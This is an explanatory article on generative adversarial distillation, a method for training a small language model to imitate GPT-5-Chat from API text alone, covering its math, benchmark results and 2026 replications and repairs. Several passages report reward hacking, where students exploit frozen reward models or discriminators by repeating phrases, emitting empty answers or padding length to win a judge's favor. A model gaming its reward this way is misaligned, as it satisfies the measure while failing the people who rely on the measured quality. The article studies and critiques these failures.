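# Generative adversarial distillation: training a student model from a proprietary model's text alone

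## Imitating a language model before November 2025

Generative adversarial distillation (GAD) is a way to train a small language model to imitate a larger one using only the larger model's written answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, Microsoft Research, November 2025) presented the method and reported that a 14-billion-parameter student came close to its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, on a test of chat answers. GAD matters because the developers of the strongest models mostly sell access to text alone, and it uses that text for a kind of training that previously required the teacher's internal probabilities.

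### What an API leaves out

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then adds one of those tokens to the text. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the behavior of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, so it takes less compute to run. In classic distillation, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities at every step, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. For example, if the teacher assigns 55% to "large" and 40% to "big", a student that matches both figures learns that the two words are nearly interchangeable, which it could not learn from the word "large" alone.

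*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes white-box distillation, which uses the teacher's output probabilities or hidden states (the vectors it computes internally), from black-box distillation, which uses only the teacher's text. Customers of a proprietary model are normally limited to black-box distillation, because they send prompts through an API (an interface for other programs) and get back only text.

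Even a customer who obtained the probabilities might struggle to use them, because models differ in their tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. If "unhappy" is one token for the teacher and two for the student, the two models have no common list of tokens on which to compare probabilities. The same problem occurs with open models. Chi and colleagues point out that the usual white-box methods do not directly fit a Qwen2.5 teacher with Llama students, although anyone can download both.

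### Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers

The default black-box method is sequence-level knowledge distillation (SeqKD), which Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, devised for machine translation. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the teacher gives answer y to prompt x, and q(y | x) for the student's probability of the same answer. The SeqKD loss is

L = −E[log q(y_teacher | x)]

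where the average E runs over the prompts and the teacher's answers to them. Training lowers L by raising the probability of each token in the teacher's answer, given the tokens before it. In other words, SeqKD is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a dataset that the teacher wrote.

Kim and Rush started from a loss that sums over every possible translation, weighting each by the teacher's probability for it. That sum is infeasible to compute, so they kept only the best translation that a search found. For German to English, that one sentence held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Their best student still ran ten times faster than its teacher with little drop in quality. In 2023, chat models such as Alpaca and Vicuna were trained the same way on API text, and *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes this method as the de facto standard.

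The best-known weakness of imitating a teacher's text is exposure bias. During training, the student predicts token 200 of an answer from the teacher's first 199 tokens. In use, it has to predict token 200 from its own first 199, and if those contain a mistake, it is continuing a text unlike those it was trained on. If the student made independent mistakes at a rate of one per 100 tokens, fewer than 1 in 100 of its 500-token answers would contain none. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a 2011 result from imitation learning that bounds the damage. If the learner errs at a rate ε on the states the expert visits, then in the worst case its extra loss over T steps grows as εT², since one early error may spoil everything after it. Researchers have disagreed about how much exposure bias hurts real language models, and at least one group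 argued in 2019 that it may not be critical.

Chen and colleagues also object that SeqKD trains the student on good answers but never marks bad ones as bad, which seems just as serious a problem. The student's characteristic errors can survive because nothing in the loss singles them out.

### Letting the student write

One fix is to train the student on its own text, with the teacher scoring it. Researchers call this on-policy distillation, because "policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that acts. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard et al., 2023) developed a version called generalized knowledge distillation (GKD). The student answers a prompt, the teacher computes next-token probabilities at each position in that answer, and the loss measures the gap between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. If the student makes a mistake in line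 two of a calculation, it learns how the teacher would continue from that mistake.

Agarwal and colleagues used a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. On-policy GKD improved the students 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did in summarization, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic reasoning. On the arithmetic problems, students trained only on their own text did better than students trained on fixed answers or on a mixture of the two. This is fairly direct evidence that exposure bias hurts performance, though only in models that are very small by today's standards.

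*MiniLLM* appeared in the same month, June 2023. It too trains the student on the student's own text, but its main argument is about how to measure the gap between student and teacher. Furu Wei, one of its authors, later co-wrote the GAD paper.

### Two directions of divergence

The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

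KL divergence is zero when p and q are the same, and it is not symmetric. Forward KL, KL(p‖q), averages over the teacher's answers, while reverse KL, KL(q‖p), averages over the student's. A student with enough capacity and perfect training would learn the same distribution under either, but *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that those conditions rarely hold for language models.

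Suppose three possible answers lie in a row, and the teacher gives 49% probability to each of the outer two and 2% to the middle one. The student is too simple to form two peaks, so it can either spread its probability over all three answers or concentrate it on one of the outer two.

| Student's probabilities (left, middle, right) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
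| 90%, 9%, 1% | 1.58 | 0.64 |

Forward KL favors the spread-out student because the lopsided one gives only 1% to an answer that the teacher gives half the time. Reverse KL favors the lopsided student because the spread-out one puts 40% on an answer that the teacher almost never gives. This is why forward KL is called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution.

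For text, an answer midway between two good ones can be worthless. A programming question may have one good solution with a loop and another with recursion, but a program made from half of each will not run. Gu and colleagues argue that a small student trained with forward KL assigns probability to such text, and that it does better to learn a few of the teacher's modes well. Agarwal and colleagues found that diversity fell as they moved from forward towards reverse KL. The best choice depended on the task, although reverse KL clearly performed best for general instruction following.

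Why not simply use reverse KL on GPT-5, then? Split each divergence into two terms:

KL(p‖q) = E over teacher answers [log p(y | x)] − E over teacher answers [log q(y | x)]

KL(q‖p) = E over student answers [log q(y | x)] − E over student answers [log p(y | x)]

The log p term in the first line does not depend on the student, so it does not affect training. The remaining term is the SeqKD loss. Anyone with samples of the teacher's text can therefore minimize forward KL without knowing the teacher's probabilities.

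The log p term in the second line can't be avoided in the same way, because it is an average over the student's answers and so changes as the student changes. Computing it requires the teacher's probability for text that the student wrote, which a text-only API doesn't return. That probability can't be estimated by counting how often the teacher gives the same answer either, since the teacher will practically never produce a particular 300-token answer word for word. GKD also requires the teacher's probabilities, because its loss compares them with the student's at every position of the student's text.

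### A discriminator in place of the missing probabilities

GAD's way around this comes from image generation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. A generator produces examples, and a discriminator D outputs the probability that an example is real. The two pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

min over G, max over D: E over real examples [log D(y)] + E over generated examples [log(1 − D(y))]

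Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. They also proved that, for a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is D*(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + q(y)), where p is now the distribution of real data and q the generator's. A line of algebra turns this into

log [D*(y) / (1 − D*(y))] = log [p(y) / q(y)]

The right-hand side is MiniLLM's reward, summed over a whole answer. So a classifier with access only to samples from both models can, in principle, supply the number that the API does not return. The classifier takes plain text as input, so the two models can have different tokenizers. However, the proof assumes that the classifier has unlimited capacity and has reached its optimum. The ratio also contains q, so it goes out of date whenever the student changes.

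Text brought a further difficulty. A generative adversarial network (GAN) for images learns by nudging pixel values in whatever direction raises the discriminator's score, but tokens are discrete, and no word lies 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, got past this by treating the discriminator's score as a reward r(y) and training the generator by policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning method built on the identity

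∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y) ∇log q(y)]

The generator samples some texts, the discriminator scores them, and the update raises the log-probability of each text in proportion to its score. Only the generator's probabilities are differentiated, so the reward can come from any source. Yu and colleagues first trained the generator by maximum likelihood, then alternated between updating it and retraining the discriminator on its latest output. Their generators were small recurrent networks that wrote poems, speeches and music.

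The closest precedent for the black-box setting may be in simulated robotics. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) trained a learner that had recordings of an expert but could not ask the expert for more and received no reward, much like a customer with a file of API answers. A discriminator learned to separate the expert's actions from the learner's, and its output served as the learner's training signal. On a simulated humanoid, the method reached expert performance with every amount of data tested, while plain copying of the expert's actions never passed 60% of the expert's performance. Plain copying did better on one simpler task, a robot arm reaching for a target. The adversarial method also needed about as much practice as training the expert by reinforcement learning had. For a language model, practice means generating text, which takes computing time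 but no further API queries.

Policy gradients are noisy, and most implementations steady them by subtracting a baseline, so that an answer counts as good only if it beats expectations. An earlier standard algorithm, PPO, trains a separate "value" network to predict that baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops that network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and rates each against the rest:

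advantage of answer i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

GAD trains its student with GRPO, which gives four answers with rewards 3, 2, 2 and 1 advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The first answer becomes more likely, the last becomes less likely, and the middle two provide no training signal. GRPO saves memory, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it often runs with far more samples per prompt than its predecessors.

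Any such method is open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without improving at what the reward was meant to measure. Developers who train chat models on human preferences typically fit a reward model once and then freeze it. As training continues, the chat model's answers become less like those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model's scores become unreliable and training favors whatever answers it overrates. Reward hacking can occur even when the reward uses the teacher's true probabilities. Gu and colleagues found that small students earned high scores from the teacher by repeating phrases, and that the summed reward favored short answers so strongly that students produced empty ones. They had to mix the teacher's token choices into the sampling and correct for length.

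A discriminator that keeps training is harder to hack, because the generator's new exploits soon appear among its negative examples. Chi and colleagues report that a frozen discriminator led to hacking after about 300 steps. But training both networks requires keeping them in balance. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator trained too long against a stale discriminator can collapse onto a few outputs, and that a discriminator too far ahead of the generator leaves it with almost no gradient.

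Earlier methods of distilling language models were also called "adversarial". *Adversarial Moment-Matching Distillation of Large Language Models*, a 2024 conference paper, also drew on imitation learning. GAD is more likely to be confused with *Lion* (Jiang, Chan and colleagues, 2023), whose subtitle includes "adversarial distillation of proprietary large language models" but whose method is quite different. In Lion, ChatGPT answers prompts as the teacher, compares its answers with the student's as a referee, and writes new prompts. Half of the new prompts are similar to those on which the student fell furthest behind, and half are based on easier ones. Three rounds of 6,000 new prompts, added to an initial 52,000, gave 70,000 training examples.

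Lion trains its student by plain fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers, so it is SeqKD with an adaptive choice of prompts and still has exposure bias. It also has to send the student's answers to ChatGPT for grading in every round. GAD keeps its prompts fixed, collects the teacher's answers once, and grades the student's answers with a discriminator that the student's developer owns.

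## The GAD method and its first results, November 2025

GAD starts from a set of prompts, each paired with one answer from the teacher. For *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research took 200,000 samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M-Clean and collected GPT-5-Chat's answer to each prompt. LMSYS-Chat-1M-Clean is a filtered set of conversations people had with chatbots on a public comparison site.

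The generator is the student itself. The discriminator begins as a copy of the student with one addition, a small output layer (a "head") that turns the network's internal vector at the last token into a single number. Its input is the prompt x followed by one answer y, and its output is a score, D(y). The input does not include the teacher's answer for comparison, so the discriminator scores each student answer on its own. The objective has the same two-sided form as in the original GANs:

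max over G, min over D: E[−log σ(D(y_t) − D(G(x)))]

Here y_t is the teacher's stored answer, G(x) is an answer sampled from the student, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity inside the average is the Bradley-Terry loss, a standard loss for pairs. It is near zero when the teacher's answer scores far above the student's and equals log 2, about 0.69, when the two scores are equal.

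### One training step in numbers

Training lasts three epochs, or passes through the data. The first is a warmup, in which the student fine-tunes on the teacher's answers (plain SeqKD) while the discriminator learns to score those answers above the student's. The other two epochs are adversarial. In each step, the student generates eight answers to each of 256 prompts. The discriminator scores these answers, and GRPO updates the student using the scores as rewards. The discriminator then trains on the same answers, each paired with the teacher's answer to the same prompt.

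Suppose the teacher's answer to one prompt scores 2.0 and the student writes four answers instead of eight, to keep the arithmetic short. The student's first answer scores 0.5, so the gap is 1.5, σ(1.5) is 0.82, and −log 0.82 is 0.20.

| Student answer | Score | Bradley-Terry loss | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.34 | 1.46 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.10 | −1.10 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.12 | −0.73 |

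The advantages depend only on the four student scores, which have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.55. Answer 2 gets the largest advantage, so the student's update raises its probability most. It also has the largest loss, so the discriminator's update puts the most weight on lowering its score relative to the teacher's, and a habit that the teacher lacks soon stops getting a high reward.

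In the formula, the student maximizes the whole loss. In practice, Ye and colleagues use D(G(x)) alone as the reward, which rises whenever the loss does but does not flatten out when the student scores far below the teacher.

### Why the reward transfers behavior

A score built to tell two models apart can teach one to behave like the other because the best possible discriminator recovers the ratio of the two models' probabilities, as in the original GANs. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove this for the Bradley-Terry loss in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*.

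Write p(y) and q(y) for the teacher's and the student's probabilities of answer y to a fixed prompt. Take two answers, a and b, and let d = D(a) − D(b). The discriminator meets the teacher's a paired with the student's b with probability p(a)q(b), and the teacher's b paired with the student's a with probability p(b)q(a). Together these cases add to the loss

−p(a)q(b) log σ(d) − p(b)q(a) log σ(−d)

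This is smallest when σ(d) equals the first probability's share of the two, p(a)q(b) / [p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a)], which rearranges to

d = log [p(a)/q(a)] − log [p(b)/q(b)]

A single score function meets this condition for every pair of answers at once:

D*(y) = log [p(y)/q(y)] + c

The constant c can differ between prompts but not between answers to the same prompt, because the loss depends only on differences between scores. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the student does the reverse. The best discriminator then scores A higher than B by log 16, about 2.77.

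Apart from the constant, this is *MiniLLM*'s reward, so in the ideal case GAD takes the same step towards a lower reverse KL. The gradient of reverse KL is

∇KL(q‖p) = E over student answers [(log q(y) − log p(y)) ∇log q(y)]

The product rule gives one more term, E[∇log q(y)], but it is zero because the student's probabilities always sum to 1. The policy gradient for the reward D* is

E[D*(y) ∇log q(y)] = E[(log p(y) − log q(y)) ∇log q(y)] + c E[∇log q(y)] = −∇KL(q‖p)

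The last term vanishes for the same reason. A small step therefore raises the expected score exactly when it lowers reverse KL, even though p is unknown.

This holds only at the current student, because D* depends on q. If a perfect discriminator were frozen and the student trained against it for a long time, the student would maximize the average of log [p(y)/q_old(y)], which it would do best by putting all its probability on the answer with the largest ratio. Suppose the teacher gives some odd answer 1% of the time and the old student gave it 0.001% of the time. The ratio is 1,000, and if no other answer has a higher one, the student would learn to always give that answer. A frozen discriminator is therefore open to reward hacking even if it was perfect when it was frozen.

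To test a fixed discriminator, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a student for one epoch, froze it while they trained a discriminator on its answers for two epochs, and then trained the student with that discriminator as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, close to the limit of 1,536. When the discriminator kept training, answer length stayed steady. The paper describes GAD as stable over "thousands of training steps", but its plot of answer length covers only about steps 800 to 2,000.

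### Where practice departs from the ideal

In practice, the discriminator is trained on one teacher answer per prompt, without access to p(y), so it has to learn from patterns that recur across prompts. Tone, layout and length are easy to learn this way. Learning whether a date is correct is much harder, particularly because the discriminator started as a copy of the student and has no more factual knowledge. GAD's reward therefore probably reflects the teacher's style more than its knowledge.

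GRPO also changes the step. Subtracting the group's mean score harmlessly removes the constant c, but dividing by the standard deviation is riskier. If all four scores in the example above shrank to a tenth of their size, the advantages would be the same, so a near-tie pushes the student as strongly as a clear ranking. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show that the resulting error in the advantages can grow in proportion to the discriminator's noise divided by the spread of the scores. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter student with GAD, about 8.5% of groups had a spread below 15% of the overall spread, and this share barely changed over 1,500 steps.

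The Bradley-Terry loss does nothing to prevent such near-ties. Cui and colleagues prove that, for a given teacher score and a given average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's answers score the same. This is compatible with the density-ratio result, in which different answers should get different scores, because that result assumes that either model could have written any answer. That assumption gives the discriminator a reason to rank the student's answers. But with one stored teacher answer per prompt, which the student will practically never reproduce, any such reason has to come from other prompts.

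In practice, GAD therefore only approximates reverse KL. Its rewards are noisy, and GRPO reweights prompts by the spread of their scores, limits the size of each update, and adds a small penalty for drifting from a reference model.

A toy experiment by Ye and colleagues tested whether the approximation still favors the teacher's peaks. The teacher was a distribution with several peaks over the digits 0 to 9, and the student was a single bell curve that learned from samples alone. The SeqKD student spread its probability over all the digits, while the GAD student concentrated on peaks it could reach, as expected under reverse KL. Having only ten possible outputs is close to the ideal case, since a discriminator can train on each one many times. The toy student also used REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, instead of GRPO.

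### Results for five students

Ye and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 and two Llama students, which their developers had already tuned to follow instructions. The 14-billion-parameter (14B) student took about 30 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Chen and colleagues later gave a figure of about 40 hours on eight of these processors for a 7B student.

For the tests, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each prompt, then rated both the reference and the student's answer from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues give the formula for the judge score as 100 × S/(S + R), averaged over prompts, where S is the student's rating and R is the reference's. A score of 50 means parity with GPT-4o. The main test set was 500 held-out LMSYS prompts. Three other sets (Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna) had 832 prompts in total, from sources not used in training.

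| Student | LMSYS: undistilled | SeqKD | GAD | Mean of other three: undistilled | SeqKD | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

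GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7 on LMSYS and averaged 49.8 on the other three sets.

GAD scored higher than SeqKD in all 20 comparisons, which covered every student on every test set. It also scored higher in seven of eight comparisons when Qwen2.5 14B was the teacher and the Llama models were the students. The gains on LMSYS were modest, from 0.5 to 1.6 points. On the other test sets, SeqKD barely helped the Qwen students and made the 14B one slightly worse, while GAD improved all five students.

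People also preferred GAD's answers when Ye and colleagues had annotators compare outputs from three of the students on LMSYS prompts. GAD beat SeqKD 52% to 8% with Qwen 7B, 68% to 24% with Qwen 14B, and 44% to 16% with Llama 8B, and the rest were ties. It also won all three comparisons with the undistilled models. The paper doesn't say how many prompts the annotators saw, but every percentage is a multiple of 4, as it would be with 25 prompts per comparison. If so, the Llama result against SeqKD was eleven wins to four losses. A fair coin would give a split at least that lopsided about 12% of the time, but all six comparisons favored GAD, which is more convincing than any single result.

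The ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of the method, suggest that GAD is sensitive to its setup. Ye and colleagues ran each on a single student:

| Student and variant | LMSYS | Mean of other three |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Without student warmup | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Without discriminator warmup | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| SeqKD | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Qwen 3B, GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
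| Cross-entropy discriminator loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| SeqKD | 47.5 | 46.2 |

When the discriminator had not been trained beforehand, two epochs of adversarial training left the 7B student slightly worse than plain fine-tuning did. Using the cross-entropy loss from the original GANs, which trains the discriminator to classify answers one at a time, removed most of GAD's advantage over SeqKD. In theory, this loss and GAD's pairwise loss lead to the same ratio of probabilities, so the difference must come from how well a real network learns that ratio. The pairwise loss probably works better because both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the discriminator does not have to learn how scores on different prompts compare.

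Ye and colleagues also counted the n-grams (runs of one to six tokens) that the 14B students' answers shared with the teacher's. The SeqKD student had more overlap than the GAD student but a lower judge score. They conclude that SeqKD memorizes local wording while GAD captures the teacher's overall style. The claim about SeqKD is plausible, but no experiment measured overall style directly. The overlap measure also penalizes answers longer than the teacher's, and GAD's were much longer.

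### Whether the 14B student matches GPT-5-Chat

The paper's headline result is that the 14B student is comparable to its teacher, scoring 52.1 on LMSYS to the teacher's 51.7. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that GAD beats SeqKD.

The judge score compresses differences in ratings. If the reference answer is rated 8 out of 10, an answer rated 7 scores 46.7, one rated 8 scores 50.0, and one rated 9 scores 52.9. Against that reference, the 51.7 scored by the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, corresponds to a rating of about 8.56, and the student's 52.1 to about 8.70. The 14B model scored 50.0 before distillation, which put it level with GPT-4o on this measure and only 1.7 points behind the teacher.

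Small gaps in the score can still reflect large differences in preference. Cui and colleagues, using a different judge model, report win rates against the reference alongside the scores. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.2 on LMSYS and won 53.2% of the time, while the undistilled Qwen 3B scored 45.8 and won 11.9% of the time. A gap of 1.7 points may therefore reflect a real difference in quality. But on Vicuna, GPT-4o gave the undistilled 14B model 50.0 and GPT-5-Chat 49.9, so its scores there can't show that distillation closed a gap between the two models.

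Ye and colleagues' choice of checkpoints (saved versions of a student) also favors the student. They saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers had an "acceptable" length. They do not define the acceptable range or describe a separate validation set for choosing. The two adversarial epochs would yield about 32 checkpoints. If chance moved each one's average score by 0.2 points, the best of 32 equally good checkpoints would score about 0.4 points too high, which is the entire gap between student and teacher. They applied the same rule to SeqKD, so it distorts that comparison less, but the teacher had no checkpoints to choose from.

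On LMSYS, the GAD student's answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher, 322 for the undistilled model and 319 for SeqKD. GAD roughly preserved the original model's answer length on Vicuna, where the 14B student went from 475 tokens to 500, but not on LMSYS, although Ye and colleagues write that it keeps the original model's length distribution. Successful imitation would match the teacher's lengths instead. An ideal discriminator would penalize answers a third longer than the teacher's, so this one evidently did not penalize them enough.

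Extra length may well have raised the scores, because GPT-4o's grading prompt lists "level of detail" as a criterion along with helpfulness, relevance and accuracy. On LMSYS, the three Qwen students trained with GAD wrote 94 to 120 more tokens per answer than their SeqKD counterparts and scored 1.4 to 1.6 points higher. The two Llama students wrote 43 and 75 more tokens and scored 0.5 and 0.6 points higher. This pattern is what we would expect if GPT-4o favored detailed answers, but five students from two model families are too few to confirm it.

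Answer length could also explain part of SeqKD's low scores on unfamiliar prompts. Ye and colleagues attribute those scores to reinforcement learning generalizing better than fine-tuning. On Dolly prompts, the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, averaged only 149 tokens per answer and scored 49.8. SeqKD shortened the 14B student's answers from 202 tokens to 151, nearly as short as the teacher's, and the student's score fell from 49.1 to 48.2. With GAD, the student's answers grew to 263 tokens and its score rose to 50.4, above the teacher's.

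Length alone does not explain the scores, however. The teacher's LMSYS answers were barely longer than the SeqKD student's but scored 1.1 points higher, and the undistilled Qwen 3B wrote much longer Dolly answers than the teacher but scored far lower. Separating the effect of length from that of answer quality would require comparing answers of equal length or using tests with answers that a program can check. Other researchers ran such program-checked tests in 2026.

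## Replications, cheaper rivals and repairs in 2026

In February 2026, Baseten's *Distillation without the dark* described a small replication of GAD. Baseten, a company that sells model training, distilled Qwen3-4B from about 20,000 GPT-5.2 answers, a tenth as much data as the original GAD study used. Training took about ten hours on eight Nvidia processors.

Baseten made two changes to the method. In the adversarial phase, it trained only the discriminator's output head and froze the rest of the network, so each update takes much less compute. In the warmup, which lasted only 110 steps, it capped the student's answers at slightly longer than the longest teacher answer in the batch, so that the student couldn't gain an early advantage by padding. It did not test whether either change helped. *TAD* (2026), which applies adversarial distillation to robot control, later dropped the separate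 discriminator warmup.

Over 2,400 adversarial steps, the student's answers stayed about the same length and its average reward rose. The reward could rise without the student improving, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so all the scores can drift upward together. The only evidence on quality is a single GPT-4o evaluation, in which the GAD student beat the warmup student and GPT-5.2 beat both. The warmup student had only 100 steps of fine-tuning, so this result doesn't show whether GAD would beat SeqKD given equal training. The replication mainly shows that another team could run GAD stably with a different teacher and student.

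### Preference pairs instead of a discriminator

In April, Chen and colleagues argued that the adversarial loop is unnecessary. In their method, SODA, the student writes one answer to each prompt before any training. Each prompt then has a pair of answers, with the teacher's marked as better and the student's as worse. The student fine-tunes on the teacher's answers for three epochs, then trains on the pairs for one epoch with direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method of learning from preferences without a separate reward model. The loss is

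L = −E[log σ(β log [q(y_t)/q_w(y_t)] − β log [q(y_0)/q_w(y_0)])]

Here q is the student in training, q_w is a copy of the student frozen at the end of fine-tuning, y_t is the teacher's answer, y_0 is the student's original answer, and β is 0.1. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with β log [q(y)/q_w(y)] in place of the discriminator's score, so training lowers the loss by changing the student's own probabilities.

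At the start, q equals q_w, both terms are zero, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the teacher's answer by 10 and lowers that of the student's old answer by 10. The difference inside σ is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss falls to 0.13. In a 300-token answer, the average token's probability has to change by only about 3% to shift the log-probability by 10.

SODA needs much less computing than GAD because it removes the discriminator and the repeated sampling. Training Qwen 7B on eight H100 processors took about 4 hours with SODA, compared with 40 with GAD, and used 27% less memory. Generating the student's original answers added less than half an hour.

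SODA also matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 settings (four students on four test sets), with an average lead of 0.9 points. However, Chen and colleagues copied GAD's scores from Ye and colleagues' original paper and did not rerun GAD for the comparison. They call the two setups identical, but there are several differences:

| | SODA | GAD |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning before the main phase | 3 epochs | 1 epoch |
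| Choice of tokens in the test | Always the most likely | Sampled at temperature 0.8 |
| GPT-4o's ratings | Averaged over both orders of the two answers | No averaging over orders reported |

Sampling sometimes picks a poor token, so the decoding difference alone could explain some of SODA's lead. Chen and colleagues also report no answer lengths and no scores for the 14B student, which came closest to GPT-5-Chat in the original paper. Their evidence supports the claim that SODA roughly matches GAD's quality in a tenth of the time, but not the claim that SODA is better.

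The source of the negatives seems to matter, probably because a student learns little from avoiding mistakes it would never have made. When Chen and colleagues used another model family's answers as the negatives, Qwen 3B's LMSYS score fell from 49.2 to 48.0 and Llama 3B's from 49.1 to 48.2. Deliberately bad answers from GPT-4o-mini lowered the scores further, to 47.7 and 46.9.

SODA relies on the teacher's answer being better than the student's, which is usually true for small students. Chen and colleagues expect this reliance to become a problem for students of about 72 billion parameters or more, whose answers may rival the teacher's.

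### Keeping older negatives

In September, Ma and colleagues at Meta proposed keeping the adversarial loop but changing the discriminator's training data. In GAD, the discriminator trains only on the student's latest answers. If a mistake is absent from them, the discriminator isn't trained to penalize it, although the student may still make it later. The proposed method stores the 4,096 most recent comparisons between teacher and student answers and draws half of each discriminator batch from this pool. The student still learns only from its new answers.

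Their example extends the earlier one, in which the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, the student does the reverse, and the ideal discriminator scores A above B by 2.77. Now suppose the student's recent answers were split evenly between A and B. A half-and-half mixture of current and recent answers contains 35% A and 65% B, so the gap becomes

log [(0.80/0.35) / (0.20/0.65)] = log 7.43 = 2.01

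The discriminator still prefers A, but reacts less to the student's latest swing towards B.

Under GRPO, however, this change would make no difference. When a group contains only two distinct scores, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them. Older negatives affect the student only if they change the order of the scores or, when there are at least three distinct scores, their relative spacing. The order does seem to change in practice. When Ma and colleagues had the final discriminators from both methods score the same answers to 128 prompts, the two rankings within each prompt had an average correlation of 0.80.

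However, the discriminator now learns a slightly wrong target, the ratio of the teacher's probabilities to those of a mixture of old and new students. Ma and colleagues prove that its scores will still be closer to the ideal reward if the reduction in noise outweighs this bias, but they assume that this condition holds instead of measuring it.

Persistent negatives beat GAD by an average of 1.0 to 2.0 points across four test sets, depending on the student and the judge, and scored higher in all 24 individual comparisons. Ma and colleagues ran both methods with three random seeds for each student.

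Since Ma and colleagues also reran SeqKD and GAD, their results provide an independent check on GAD itself. This table gives GAD's lead over SeqKD, averaged over the four test sets:

| Judge | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (original paper) | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (rerun) | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (rerun) | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B (rerun) | 1.9 | 1.7 |

GAD beat SeqKD in 22 of the 24 comparisons in the reruns, so its advantage holds up, but the size of that advantage is much less certain. The three rerun judges scored the same answers, yet GAD's lead for the Qwen student ranged from almost nothing to nearly 2 points depending on the judge. The reruns used 748 adversarial steps, about half as many as the original, which may have weakened GAD's results somewhat.

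### Spreading out the scores

Also in September, Cui and colleagues addressed near-ties in scores. The Bradley-Terry loss favors equal scores for all the student's answers to a prompt, but GRPO can learn only from differences between those scores.

The proof uses Jensen's inequality. If the teacher's answer scores t and a student answer scores r, the loss is log(1 + e^(r − t)), which curves upward as r increases. The average loss over several student scores is therefore at least the loss at their mean, and the two are equal only if all the scores are the same. For example, if the teacher's answer scores 2, two student answers that both score 1 give an average loss of 0.31, while scores of 0 and 2 have the same mean but give 0.41. The discriminator can therefore lower its loss by giving both student answers their mean score.

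Sampling more answers barely reduces the share of groups with nearly equal scores. With a Llama 1B student, doubling the group size from 8 answers to 16 lowered that share from 8.0% to 6.8%.

One repair, groupwise reward geometry conditioning (GRGC), has two parts. The first adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss. The penalty is the squared distance between a group's eight sorted scores and a template spaced like a bell curve, at about ±0.16, ±0.49, ±0.89 and ±1.53 around the group's mean. The second part standardizes the scores and raises each one's magnitude to the power 1.5, keeping its sign, before GRPO uses them as rewards. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.35 and a score of 1.5 becomes 1.84, so the strongest and weakest answers stand out more.

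With GRGC, the share of groups with nearly equal scores in the 3B student's run fell from about 8.5% to less than 2%. Each of those left consisted of eight identical answers, which no discriminator could separate. The student's LMSYS score, with Qwen2.5-72B as judge, rose from 48.4 to 50.2, and the extra computation added only 0.06% to its time per step.

One worry is that the penalty requires a spread even when all eight answers are equally good, which would make some of the differences arbitrary. The penalty alone lowered the 3B student's score from 48.4 to 47.5 after one adversarial epoch, but it helped after two. Adding the second part helped in both cases.

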